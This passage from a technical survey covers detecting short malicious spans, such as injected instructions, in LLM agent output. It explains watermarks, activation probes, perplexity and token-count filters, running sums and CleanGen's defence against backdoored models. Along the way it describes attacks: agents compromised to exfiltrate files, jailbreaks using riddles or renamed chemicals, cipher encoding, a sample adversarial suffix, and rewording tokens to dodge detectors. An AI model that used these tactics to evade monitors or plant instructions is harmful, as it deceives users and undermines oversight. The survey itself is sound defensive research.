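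In articles that mixed human and AI sentences on the same topic, the method had some power at a 5% false positive rate even when only 10% of the 50 sentences were human. Kashtan and Kipnis also asked a person to edit 18 AI-written biographies of 51 to 80 sentences, changing 10% to 29% of the sentences in each. Every edited version scored higher than its original. The table shows how many articles passed the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, a threshold calculated by assuming that the p-values were independent.

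| Model that scored the sentences | Edited articles flagged | Unedited articles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Phi-2 | 12 of 18 | 3 of 18 |

Eighteen articles are too few for a precise error rate, but three false alarms are more than the one expected at a 5% rate. Each original scored lower than its edited version, so a threshold based on real articles might separate them better.

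In a separate test with real Wikipedia sentences inserted into AI-written articles, higher criticism was more accurate than a classifier trained on an embedding of the whole article. The classifier's poor result fits the argument about dilution. Higher criticism was also more accurate than flagging an article on its smallest p-value, which is equivalent to using the maximum score. On the 18 biographies, a test based on the smallest p-value flagged no articles, edited or not. Kashtan and Kipnis attribute this to their reference data. They had only about a hundred AI-written sentences for most sentence lengths, so no p-value could fall much below 1%, however unusual the sentence, and a rule that depends on one extreme value can't work well under this limit.

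The malicious span in the running example would be harder to detect. Kashtan and Kipnis excluded sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because their score was ineffective on them. The human edits also came from a different writer than the rest of the text, whereas a compromised agent writes the malicious span itself and may assign it a high probability.

### Finding a watermark that survives in part of a text

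A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an LLM adds to its text so that the text can be identified later. In the Gumbel-max watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random-looking number between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. The model favours tokens with high numbers. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and get a p-value for each token. These p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for human text, but watermarked text has more small ones.

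Most watermark detectors add up a score over all tokens, so editing dilutes the signal. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, using 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small model. At a 1% false positive rate, detection fell from 87.8% to 64.7% when they replaced 5% of the tokens with synonyms, and to 30.2% when they replaced the 5% with the strongest signal. Small edits can have a large effect because each token's score depends on several earlier tokens, so replacing one token also disrupts the scores of the tokens after it.

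Their alternative, the truncated goodness-of-fit test, compares the whole distribution of p-values with the one expected from human text and finds the greatest difference. It leaves out the most extreme p-values for the same reason $HC_n^+$ does. In one setting, the test is equivalent to higher criticism.

Li and colleagues also derived the conditions under which detection is possible. Suppose that in a text of $n$ tokens, a share of about $n^{-p}$ keep the watermark, and the model's uncertainty about each token, measured as the probability left over after its most likely choice, is about $n^{-q}$. A watermark needs this uncertainty because a model that is certain of the next token has no alternative to choose. In the limit of long texts, detection is possible if $q+2p<1$, and the truncated test achieves this boundary. Sum-based tests need $q+p<1/2$. For $q=0.4$ and 10,000 tokens, ignoring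 constants, a sum-based test needs about 40% of the tokens to keep the watermark, while the truncated test needs about 6%.

The gain on real text was much smaller. In one experiment, models recited or wrote poems, and Li and colleagues measured how much editing each test could tolerate. For OPT-1.3B, the truncated test tolerated changes to between 39% and 46% of the tokens, depending on the task and type of edit, only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points more than the best sum. The benefit was clearest in unedited text at very low temperature, where the model nearly always chooses its most likely token. With 400 tokens, the sums missed about 60% of watermarks, while the best version of the truncated test missed about 30%.

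*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, October 2025) compared eight such tests on three watermarks and three language models. The table shows the share of watermarked texts that three kinds of detector missed at a 1% false positive rate and low temperature. The chi-squared test divides the range of values into bins and compares the count in each bin with the expected count.

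| Watermark | Tokens | Best sum | Truncated test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 200 | 18.5% | 21.0% | 18.5% |
| Gumbel-max | 400 | 15.1% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Inverse transform | 200 | 38.7% | 51.0% | 21.8% |
| Inverse transform | 400 | 27.1% | 12.1% | 3.6% |
| SynthID | 200 | 58.8% | 61.6% | 36.4% |
| SynthID | 400 | 44.4% | 25.0% | 10.4% |

The truncated test beat the best sum on 400 tokens but did worse on 200, so its theoretical advantage doesn't guarantee a better result on short texts. He and colleagues attribute part of these tests' strength at low temperature to repetition. Models repeat themselves more at low temperature, and the repeated phrases produce repeated p-values that distort the distribution. An injected instruction might not leave such a pattern.

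They also simulated an editor who knows the key and erases the signal from the half of the tokens where it is strongest. For SynthID, the best sum then missed 94.5% of the texts and the truncated test missed 83.8%. Kuiper's test, which measures differences over the whole range of values, missed only 0.1%. But it was detecting changes to a very large number of tokens, whereas ten malicious tokens among 500 barely change the overall distribution. If a detector sorted the p-values into ten equal bins, even ten extra tokens in the lowest bin would be an excess of only about 1.5 standard deviations.

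An attacker who can test text against the detector might likewise reword the highest-scoring tokens. If this lowered $\mu$ from 3 to 2 in the running example, the maximum would catch 17% of attacks instead of 77%. The best ten-token window would still catch about 99%, because it combines the remaining signal across tokens. Higher criticism, the mean and the maximum can't use adjacency in this way because they give the same result whatever order the scores come in, which He and colleagues point out is also true of their own tests. A running-sum test, which adds up scores token by token, can use adjacency without a fixed window length.

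### Correlated scores and heavy tails

The calculations for the running example assume independent, normal scores, but real token scores are usually neither. An unusual name, for example, may span several tokens that all score high. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further token. The sum over a ten-token window then has 2.6 times the variance. With the old threshold of 4.10, the average number of benign windows that trigger an alarm rises from 0.01 per response to about 2.7. Raising the threshold to about 6.6 restores the original false positive rate, and the best window still catches about 96% of attacks.

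Heavy tails, meaning more extreme scores than a normal distribution would produce, are a greater problem for the maximum. A rare surname, a product code or a line in another language can produce such a score in a benign response. If scores instead followed a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the old threshold of 4.11 would flag about 55% of benign 500-token responses. A 1% false positive rate would require a threshold of more than ten standard deviations, far above a typical malicious token's score of 3.

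A single token at 13 standard deviations is also enough to push a ten-token window over its threshold. Capping every token score at 4 would limit each token's contribution to the window score to about 1.3, while ten moderately high scores would still add up. The cap wouldn't help with a long passage that is unusual but benign, such as a quotation in another language.

The threshold also has to depend on the length of the response. A threshold that flags 1% of benign 500-token responses by their maximum token score would flag almost 10% of benign 5,000-token responses, even if the scores were independent and normally distributed.

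Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the threshold for higher criticism from complete benign documents where enough are available, because these preserve the correlations between sentences. They cite theoretical work in which short-range correlation had little effect on the threshold, but other kinds of correlation can reduce the test's power. The same advice applies to the mean, the maximum and windows. A defender can run the full detector on benign agent responses of similar length and type, and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 responses, only ten lie above that threshold, so the estimate is rough. Calibrating individual tokens is no easier, because the maximum needs a p-value of 0.00002 in the running example, and a p-value that low occurs on average once in 50,000 benign tokens.

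## Reading token scores from a model's activations

The token scores used above can come from the model that reads or writes the text. At each of its layers, an LLM computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The vector usually has several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and it adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

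### How a probe scores a token

A linear probe multiplies the activation $x_j$ of token $j$ by a weight vector $w$ and adds a constant:

$$s_j=w\cdot x_j+b.$$

Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that activations from harmful texts score higher than activations from harmless ones. In most of the studies below, researchers labelled whole texts, so training had to find the relevant tokens without token labels.

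*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) estimates how much computation probes and separate classifiers need, using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

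Only someone who can read the model's activations gets this saving. A company that hosts the model can read them, but a customer who uses it through an API usually can't. In the running example, a defender with access could probe the research agent's model as it writes the answer, or the second agent's model as it reads that answer. Without access to either model's activations, the defender would have to run another model over the text and lose most of the saving.

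A token's activation also depends on the tokens before it, so the same words can score differently in different contexts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a test set in which the honest and deceptive answers are word for word the same, and only the scenario in the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. The two can't be told apart from the answer's text alone, but they might be from the activations. An instruction to send out a file could likewise score low if the user asked for it and high if nobody did.

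The same property makes it harder to locate the malicious span. The first words of an instruction may look harmless until the rest appears, and tokens after the span may still carry traces of it. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that adds up risk as a model writes and is trained on labels for whole responses. The paper notes that the risk may cross the threshold at a different token from the one where the harmful content begins.

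### From token scores to a probe's output

A probe also needs an aggregation rule, and the rule is often part of what training optimises. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several designs at Google DeepMind. The mean linear probe averages the token scores:

$$f_{\text{mean}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n w\cdot x_j.$$

Averaging token scores measures how much of a text has some property, rather than whether any part of it does. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, mixed sentences from financial texts into synthetic paragraphs and found that the averaged score tracked how many of the sentences dealt with a given topic. This is useful for rating company reports, but when a malicious span is short, the benign tokens around it dilute its effect on the average. Formatting tokens can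 also dilute an average. Bajwa and Poesio excluded the markers that separate turns in a conversation because these were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example.

An exponential moving average (EMA) gives recent tokens more weight. It starts at zero, and each new token updates it:

$$\mathrm{EMA}_j=\alpha\,(w\cdot x_j)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{EMA}_{j-1},\qquad f_{\text{EMA}}=\max_j \mathrm{EMA}_j.$$

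Kramár and colleagues use $\alpha=0.5$, so the current token counts for half, the previous one for a quarter, and so on. If token scores are independent, this reduces noise as much as a plain average of three tokens. They train the probe as a mean probe and apply the moving average only at inference.

In an attention probe, training also decides which tokens should count. A small neural network first turns each activation $x_j$ into a shorter vector $y_j$. Each of $H$ heads then has one vector $q_h$ that sets a token's weight and another, $v_h$, that sets its score:

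$$f_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{q_h\cdot y_j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{q_h\cdot y_j}}.$$

The probe can store the two sums for each head and update them with every new token, so it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens.

A short malicious span can still receive little of the total weight. Suppose the ten malicious tokens in the running example share one value of $q\cdot y_j$ and the 490 benign tokens share a lower one. The malicious tokens receive half of the total weight if the gap between the values is $\log 49\approx3.9$. In a text of a million tokens, the same ten tokens need a gap of about 11.5. Training a probe only on short texts does little to encourage such a large gap.

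MultiMax drops the weights and takes the highest token score for each head:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Different heads can respond to different kinds of harmful text, and each maximum can come from a different token.

The last design, the maximum of rolling means, applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the best window. For one head, with $a_j=e^{q\cdot y_j}$, its output is

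$$f_{\text{roll}}=\max_t\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}a_j}.$$

This rule is the same as the ten-token window from the previous section when the weights are equal, but it behaves more like a maximum when they are very unequal, because a single token can then dominate its window.

### Harmful requests among a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these designs on prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, but not on responses. They trained most of the probes on activations from the layer halfway through the model, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. For each design, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

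The long test prompts contained a harmful request before, after or among the code of several software projects. The benign versions contained ordinary coding requests and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the results on these prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a classifier for comparison.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 0.5% |
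| EMA of a linear probe | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Maximum of rolling means (selected probe) | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The mean linear probe flagged 0.87% of the attacks and 0.5% of the benign prompts, which is barely better than chance. It flagged 86.31% of short attacks, so it could detect a harmful request when little other text surrounded it.

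The attention probe also had a great many misses and no false alarms in the paper's results, although the paper's text says that attention probes flag too many long benign prompts. This pattern of errors shows that the problem is dilution, which a lower threshold or a different aggregation rule might reduce. Replacing the attention weights with a maximum at test time eliminated the misses, but the probe then flagged 43.97% of long benign prompts.

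Part of the problem with taking the maximum is how the thresholds were set. The researchers chose them on short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. On short benign traffic, the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged only 1.12% of prompts. The 82.14% figure therefore reflects a threshold that doesn't fit the length of the text rather than a fixed property of the 20-head design.

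The rolling probe handled the change in length much better. Its false positive rate was 0.7% on short benign traffic and 1.23% on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison with less weight on misses, which led to stricter thresholds. The rolling probe then missed 9.96% of long attacks and flagged 0.37% of long benign prompts, while the mean and attention probes still missed more than 90% of long attacks. An automated search through about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, also independently produced a version of MultiMax.

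Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times the computing resources. Activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in processor memory, so the training software has to keep moving them in and out. The simple attention probe may be good enough when the training and test texts are similar. It was among the best designs on a set of public classification datasets where they were.

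These percentages are somewhat uncertain because only 436 long attacks remained after the researchers removed those whose requests also appeared in the training data. A difference of one percentage point is therefore about four prompts at most. Resampling tests support the rolling probe over the mean, EMA, attention and MultiMax probes, but don't distinguish it from the design that the automated search found. The rolling probe also did worse when prompts changed in ways other than length. It missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns and flagged 6.71% of short, legitimate questions about security.

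Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, tested MultiMax independently on shorter texts. They inserted documents containing personal data into other documents, cut the results to 2,048 tokens, and trained probes on 1,000 examples to detect the data. On 100 test documents, MultiMax was 100% accurate, while a probe on the averaged activation was 72% accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to pooling, but the two probes also read different layers, so pooling may not explain all of it. Names and account numbers are easy to tell from ordinary prose. With 100 test documents, a perfect result is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

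### Scoring a response while the model writes it

*Constitutional Classifiers++* is more relevant to checking responses. Its classifiers protect Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to provide help it would normally refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version examined prompts and responses separately. Attackers got around it by having the model write in riddles or replace the names of chemicals with names of food flavourings, so that the response looked harmless without the prompt. The new classifiers judge the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Most of the responses they target are harmful because they answer a harmful request, not because they hide an instruction in a useful answer.

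The probe must score every token, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one then explains how to make a weapon. If every position counted equally in training, the shared paragraph would appear once with a harmful label and once with a harmless one, which would push the probe's predicted probability of harm for that paragraph towards 50%.

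Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in two steps. They first average the token scores over the latest $M$ positions, with $M=16$:

$$\bar z_t=\frac1M\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}s_{t-i}.$$

They then compare the smoothed score with the exchange's label at each position, and weight the resulting errors by

$$\omega_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$, a position with a smoothed score of 4 gets almost 3,000 times as much weight as one with a score of −4. In a harmful exchange, training concentrates on the passages that already look harmful and gives little weight to the harmless opening. The highest-scoring passage also gets the most weight in a harmless exchange, so training lowers the scores that would cause a false alarm. This suits how the system is used, since an alarm at any point stops the rest of the response.

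The probe used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people who had not contributed to the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with a chatbot. About 1.4% of the attacks then succeeded, so the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which takes much more compute to run. However, it flagged more benign scientific requests. Using fewer layers made the probe worse, as did leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting.

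Attacks succeeded less often with smoothing windows of about 16 tokens than with no smoothing or much longer windows. Without smoothing, one odd token can cause a false alarm, which matters more at a false positive rate as low as 0.1%. A very long window again dilutes the scores of a few malicious tokens with those of the benign tokens around them.

The best window length depends on how long the harmful passages are, and an answer about weapons can contain many harmful sentences. Under the assumptions of the previous section, a 16-token window around the ten malicious tokens in the running example would have an expected score of 7.5, well above a threshold of about 4.1. If the attacker changed only a five-token email address, the expected score would fall to 3.75, below the threshold, and detection would no longer be reliable. When the probe is in use, an exponential moving average (EMA)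 replaces the window because the EMA needs to store only one number between tokens.

### Suspicious words in harmless text

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026), a study with co-authors from Anthropic, found that probes like these still flag legitimate discussions of biology and chemistry despite smoothing, because a few technical terms score very high. The researchers attribute this to softmax weights and hard maxima, which both let a handful of tokens decide the result. Adding more benign scientific text to the training data had not been enough to prevent it.

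The probe averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows. A second change to the training penalises uneven scores in benign exchanges, where isolated peaks are most likely to be false alarms. On prompts and responses about biological weapons, the method raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong baselines. It brought little improvement on more general high-risk conversations, which were about a tenth as long.

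Short spans can still meet the requirement for sustained evidence because the windows overlap. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so all eight can come from a single passage of 23 tokens. In the running example, seven windows contain the whole malicious span and two more contain nine of its ten tokens. The overlap also weakens the protection against odd words, since one extreme token raises 16 windows, so much of the protection must come from the averaging within each window and from the penalty in training.

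He, Sel and colleagues also tested probes on models that attackers had fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers. Probes trained on the original models reached an AUROC of about 0.99 without retraining. This suggests that probes may also work on an agent whose weights an attacker has altered, though fine-tuning a model to use a cipher is different from giving it a backdoor.

Probes can also respond to features unrelated to the words. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products. The usual test for such probes compares the moment after an agent reads an injection with other moments in attacked runs. These moments also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. Such statistics can distinguish the moments without any activations,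 with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. A high AUROC in this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe responds to the injected tokens.

### Asking a language model about uncertain cases

A cascade uses the cheap probe on everything and a slower language model on only part of the traffic. In the version by Kramár and colleagues, two thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$ divide the probe's scores into three ranges:

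$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{benign}, & f\le\tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict}, & \tau_1<f<\tau_2,\\ \text{malicious}, & f\ge\tau_2.\end{cases}$$

Widening the middle range costs more and doesn't always improve accuracy, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Their margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the lower figure fits the reported cost better.

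In Anthropic's cascade, when the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, so the probe alone can't trigger a refusal. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe's errors were less correlated with those of an external classifier than the errors of two external classifiers were with each other.

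Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. It used about one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checks every exchange. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, attackers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions.

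For short malicious spans, the main benefit is that the first stage can have a much higher false positive rate. In the running example, raising that rate from 1% to 5.5% increases the share of attacks that the maximum rule catches from about 77% to about 94%. The language model must still detect the ten malicious tokens, and in both of these cascades it classifies the whole text. A malicious response that gets a low score from the probe never reaches the language model.

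Both teams consider their probes ready for use, and Google DeepMind has already used findings from its study to help protect public versions of Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

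## Scoring tokens by how improbable they are

An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so running one over a text shows how unexpected each token is. This score needs no training and no examples of attacks. It is useful only if the model assigns low probabilities to tokens in the malicious span, which depends on how the attacker wrote the span and which model does the scoring.

### Surprisal and perplexity

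The surprisal of a token $y_t$ is the negative logarithm of its probability given all the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$:

$$s_t=-\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.91. The perplexity of a text is the exponential of its average surprisal:

$$\mathrm{PP}=\exp\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n s_t\Bigr).$$

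If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is about 3.2. The model predicted these tokens about as well as if it had been choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

Suppose that the ten malicious tokens in the running example are a string of nonsense with an average surprisal of 9, while the 490 benign tokens average 2. The whole response then averages 2.14, which gives a perplexity of 8.5, compared with 7.4 without the string. Benign responses on different topics can easily differ by more than that. Windowed perplexity applies the same formula to short runs of tokens and keeps the highest result. A ten-token window over the string has a perplexity of about 8,100, and a 20-token window that is half nonsense still has a perplexity of about 245.

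### Perplexity filters on injected emails

Some attacks produce nonsense because an algorithm tries many token sequences and keeps those that best make the target model obey, even if they are meaningless. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that includes "punish inac Competitive thinks shipped UNT Youtube". The Google DeepMind team tested perplexity filters on emails that an agent retrieves for its user, where the injected text tries to make the agent send out private data.

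The Beam Search attack produced nonsense of this kind, and the Actor Critic and TAP attacks produced readable instructions. With a false positive rate of at most 1% on benign emails, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search injections aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and about 69% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable injections. A window of 20 tokens worked best among the lengths tested, catching 81% of the nonsense injections with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

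The filter is therefore strong against an attack that newer models may resist anyway. After Google trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of injections, Beam Search injections succeeded without any filter in 4.2% of tests with an email tool and in none with a calendar tool. TAP injections still succeeded in 53.6% of the email tests and 94.6% of the calendar tests.

Shi and colleagues also warn of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which can have high perplexity without any attack. They set their thresholds on emails, so the false positive rate could be much higher for an agent that writes code or cites many web pages. The defender can score the text with any model whose token probabilities are available, and doesn't need access to the agent's model.

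### Counting characters per token

An attacker can also hide an instruction by encoding it. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and Base64 turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Many LLMs can decode such text even when a safety filter can't.

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects encoded prompts using only the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, without running a model. A tokenizer builds its vocabulary by merging sequences of characters that often occur together, so common words get their own tokens, while encoded text breaks into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character English passage went from 128 tokens (4.8 characters per token) to 294 tokens (2.1 characters per token) after it was encoded with a Caesar cipher.

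They encoded about 20,000 English prompts in five ways and measured the average number of characters per token with four tokenizers. The best threshold was between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, depending on the tokenizer, and it classified at least 99.7% of the prompts correctly. Perplexity scores from three small models did not clearly separate encoded prompts from ordinary ones.

The encoded prompts in these tests were entirely in code. If ten tokens in the running example averaged 2.1 characters and the other 490 averaged 4.8, the whole response would average about 4.75, far above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest a sliding window of five tokens for mixed text, but they give only one example, which is not enough to estimate a false positive rate. Prices, file names and product codes can also split into short tokens, so a five-token window would probably flag many benign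 responses.

Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token. One proposed remedy is to first use the older GPT-2 tokenizer to recognise these scripts, because it often needs several tokens for a single Chinese character.

### Adding up scores with a running sum

A running sum, unlike a window, needs no fixed length. It starts at $S_0=0$ and changes with each token:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-c).$$

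Here $x_t$ is the token's score and $c$ is an allowance subtracted from each score. If benign tokens mostly score below $c$, the sum keeps returning to zero, whereas a run of high scores makes it climb until it crosses a threshold. E. S. Page published this test, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), in 1954. The table shows six invented token scores with $c=2$ and a threshold of 6.

| Token | Score $x_t$ | $x_t-c$ | Running sum $S_t$ |
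|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

The alarm comes at token 6. The sum was last zero at token 3, so the estimated start of the malicious span is token 4. A single score of 7 among low ones would have raised the sum from zero to only 5, which is too low to trigger the alarm. The sum at any token equals the largest total of $x_i-c$ over all runs of tokens ending at that token, or zero if every total is negative. The test therefore searches windows of every length with one small calculation per token.

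Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply a running sum to entropy instead of surprisal. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p(v\mid y_{<t})\log p(v\mid y_{<t}),$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only about 0.06, but the surprisal is 4.6 if the unlikely token appears. An odd token can also affect both measures afterwards. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) provides a way to test for this. It replaces a word in a model's output as the model writes, then measures surprisal and entropy over the next eight tokens.

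The detector targets user prompts that end in an optimised suffix, including suffixes that an algorithm has kept fluent. Such an algorithm has more plausible tokens to choose from where entropy is high, so the suffix tends to raise entropy for many tokens in a row. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use the median entropy of the fixed system prompt as a baseline, measure how far each user token's entropy is above or below it in units of typical variation, and add up the results with $c=0$.

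They tested the running sum on 1,012 prompts from five attacks and 1,012 benign prompts, which they selected so that the two groups had similar perplexity. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore distinguished the groups no better than guessing. On Llama 2 7B, the running sum had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the best windowed perplexity. Across six models, it did better on four, tied on one and did worse on one.

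In another test, with 724 attacks and a slightly larger number of benign prompts, Alshaalan and Rodrigues made the benign prompts increasingly improbable. The windowed detector used 15-token windows, and they reset both thresholds at each level of improbability to get the best F1 score.

| Perplexity of benign prompts compared with fluent attacks | Entropy running sum: AUROC | Entropy running sum: false positives | Windowed perplexity: AUROC | Windowed perplexity: false positives |
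|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.84 | 29% | 0.81 | 37% |
| Twice as high | 0.89 | 20% | 0.73 | 49% |
| Three times as high | 0.90 | 18% | 0.67 | 99% |

Windowed perplexity failed because it gave many benign prompts higher scores than attacks. Its performance dropped less in the larger test, where its average AUROC over six models fell from 0.83 to 0.80, while the entropy detector's stayed at about 0.88. The entropy detector's false positive rate of 18 to 29% is far too high for an alarm that blocks text, but the detector could serve as the first stage of a cascade. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, it let 42% skip the safety classifier Llama Guard with no loss in F1 score.

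The running sum also located the attacks well. On Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the prompts that triggered an alarm were attacks with the alarm inside the suffix, and the rest were benign prompts. The figure for windowed perplexity was 17 to 46%, depending on the window length, partly because many of its windows also covered harmless text before the suffix.

Most of this gain came from the running sum rather than from entropy. On Llama 2 7B, the running sum reached an AUROC of 0.92 with surprisal as the token score and 0.88 with entropy. Using only the highest token score gave 0.78 with surprisal and 0.71 with entropy. The advantage over windowed perplexity disappeared when Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold without examples of the attack they were testing. The average F1 score was then between 0.45 and 0.49 for the entropy detector and between 0.47 and 0.51 for the best perplexity windows.

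For agent responses, a running sum on surprisal seems more promising than the entropy detector. An ordinary instruction needs no optimised suffix, so there is no particular reason to expect it to raise entropy. Setting $c=0$ is risky in long responses. If a benign 500-token response averaged 0.1 units per token above the baseline, the sum would drift up by about 50. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave injections in retrieved text and tool results to future work.

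### Comparing an output token's probability with a reference

The text in these experiments came from outside the model that scored it, but a compromised agent writes the malicious span itself, so its own model may assign every token a high probability. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the expected surprisal of each token equals the entropy at that point, whether or not the text is harmful. A ratio test therefore compares the token's probability with a second probability that the attacker has not influenced.

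Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, introduced such a test for models with backdoors. Their method, CleanGen, gets the second probability from a reference model:

$$\text{suspicion}_t=\frac{P(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

In this formula, $y_{<t}$ includes the prompt. The suspect model generates four tokens at a time, and the reference model checks all four in one pass. If any token has a ratio of 20 or more, CleanGen discards the first such token and everything after it, generates a replacement token with the reference model, and then resumes generation with the suspect model.

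Suppose the research agent's model has a backdoor and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Forward" as the first word of the malicious instruction, while the reference model assigns it 0.001. The ratio is 600. After "Forward", both models may assign a high probability to "the", perhaps 0.9 and 0.6, so the ratio drops to 1.5. High ratios may appear only at the start of the span and at unpredictable details such as the attacker's address. These are enough for CleanGen because replacing the first word can prevent the rest, but a rule that averages over the span would lose much of the signal.

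CleanGen's experiments covered five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the responses contained what the attacker wanted. The last column is for a common alternative, which removes some of the model's weights and then retrains it on clean data.

| Effect of the backdoor | No defence | CleanGen | Removing weights and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% | 12% |
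| Inserts the attacker's code | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Favours a brand | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Produces harmful content over several turns | 65% | 2% | 2% |
| Produces harmful content in one turn | 77% | 3% | 11% |

CleanGen hardly changed the models' scores on MT-bench, a test of helpfulness, whereas the alternative lowered them by 0.9 to 2.3 points on a ten-point scale. With CleanGen, generation took 30% longer on average.

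On benign queries, CleanGen's reference model replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens. This is harmless if the replacements are sensible, but a detector that flagged a response for a single such token would raise too many false alarms. Even if only 1% of benign tokens passed the threshold, each independently, more than 99% of benign 500-token responses would contain at least one. To use CleanGen's ratio to detect malicious responses, a defender would need a stricter threshold or a rule that requires more evidence than one token.

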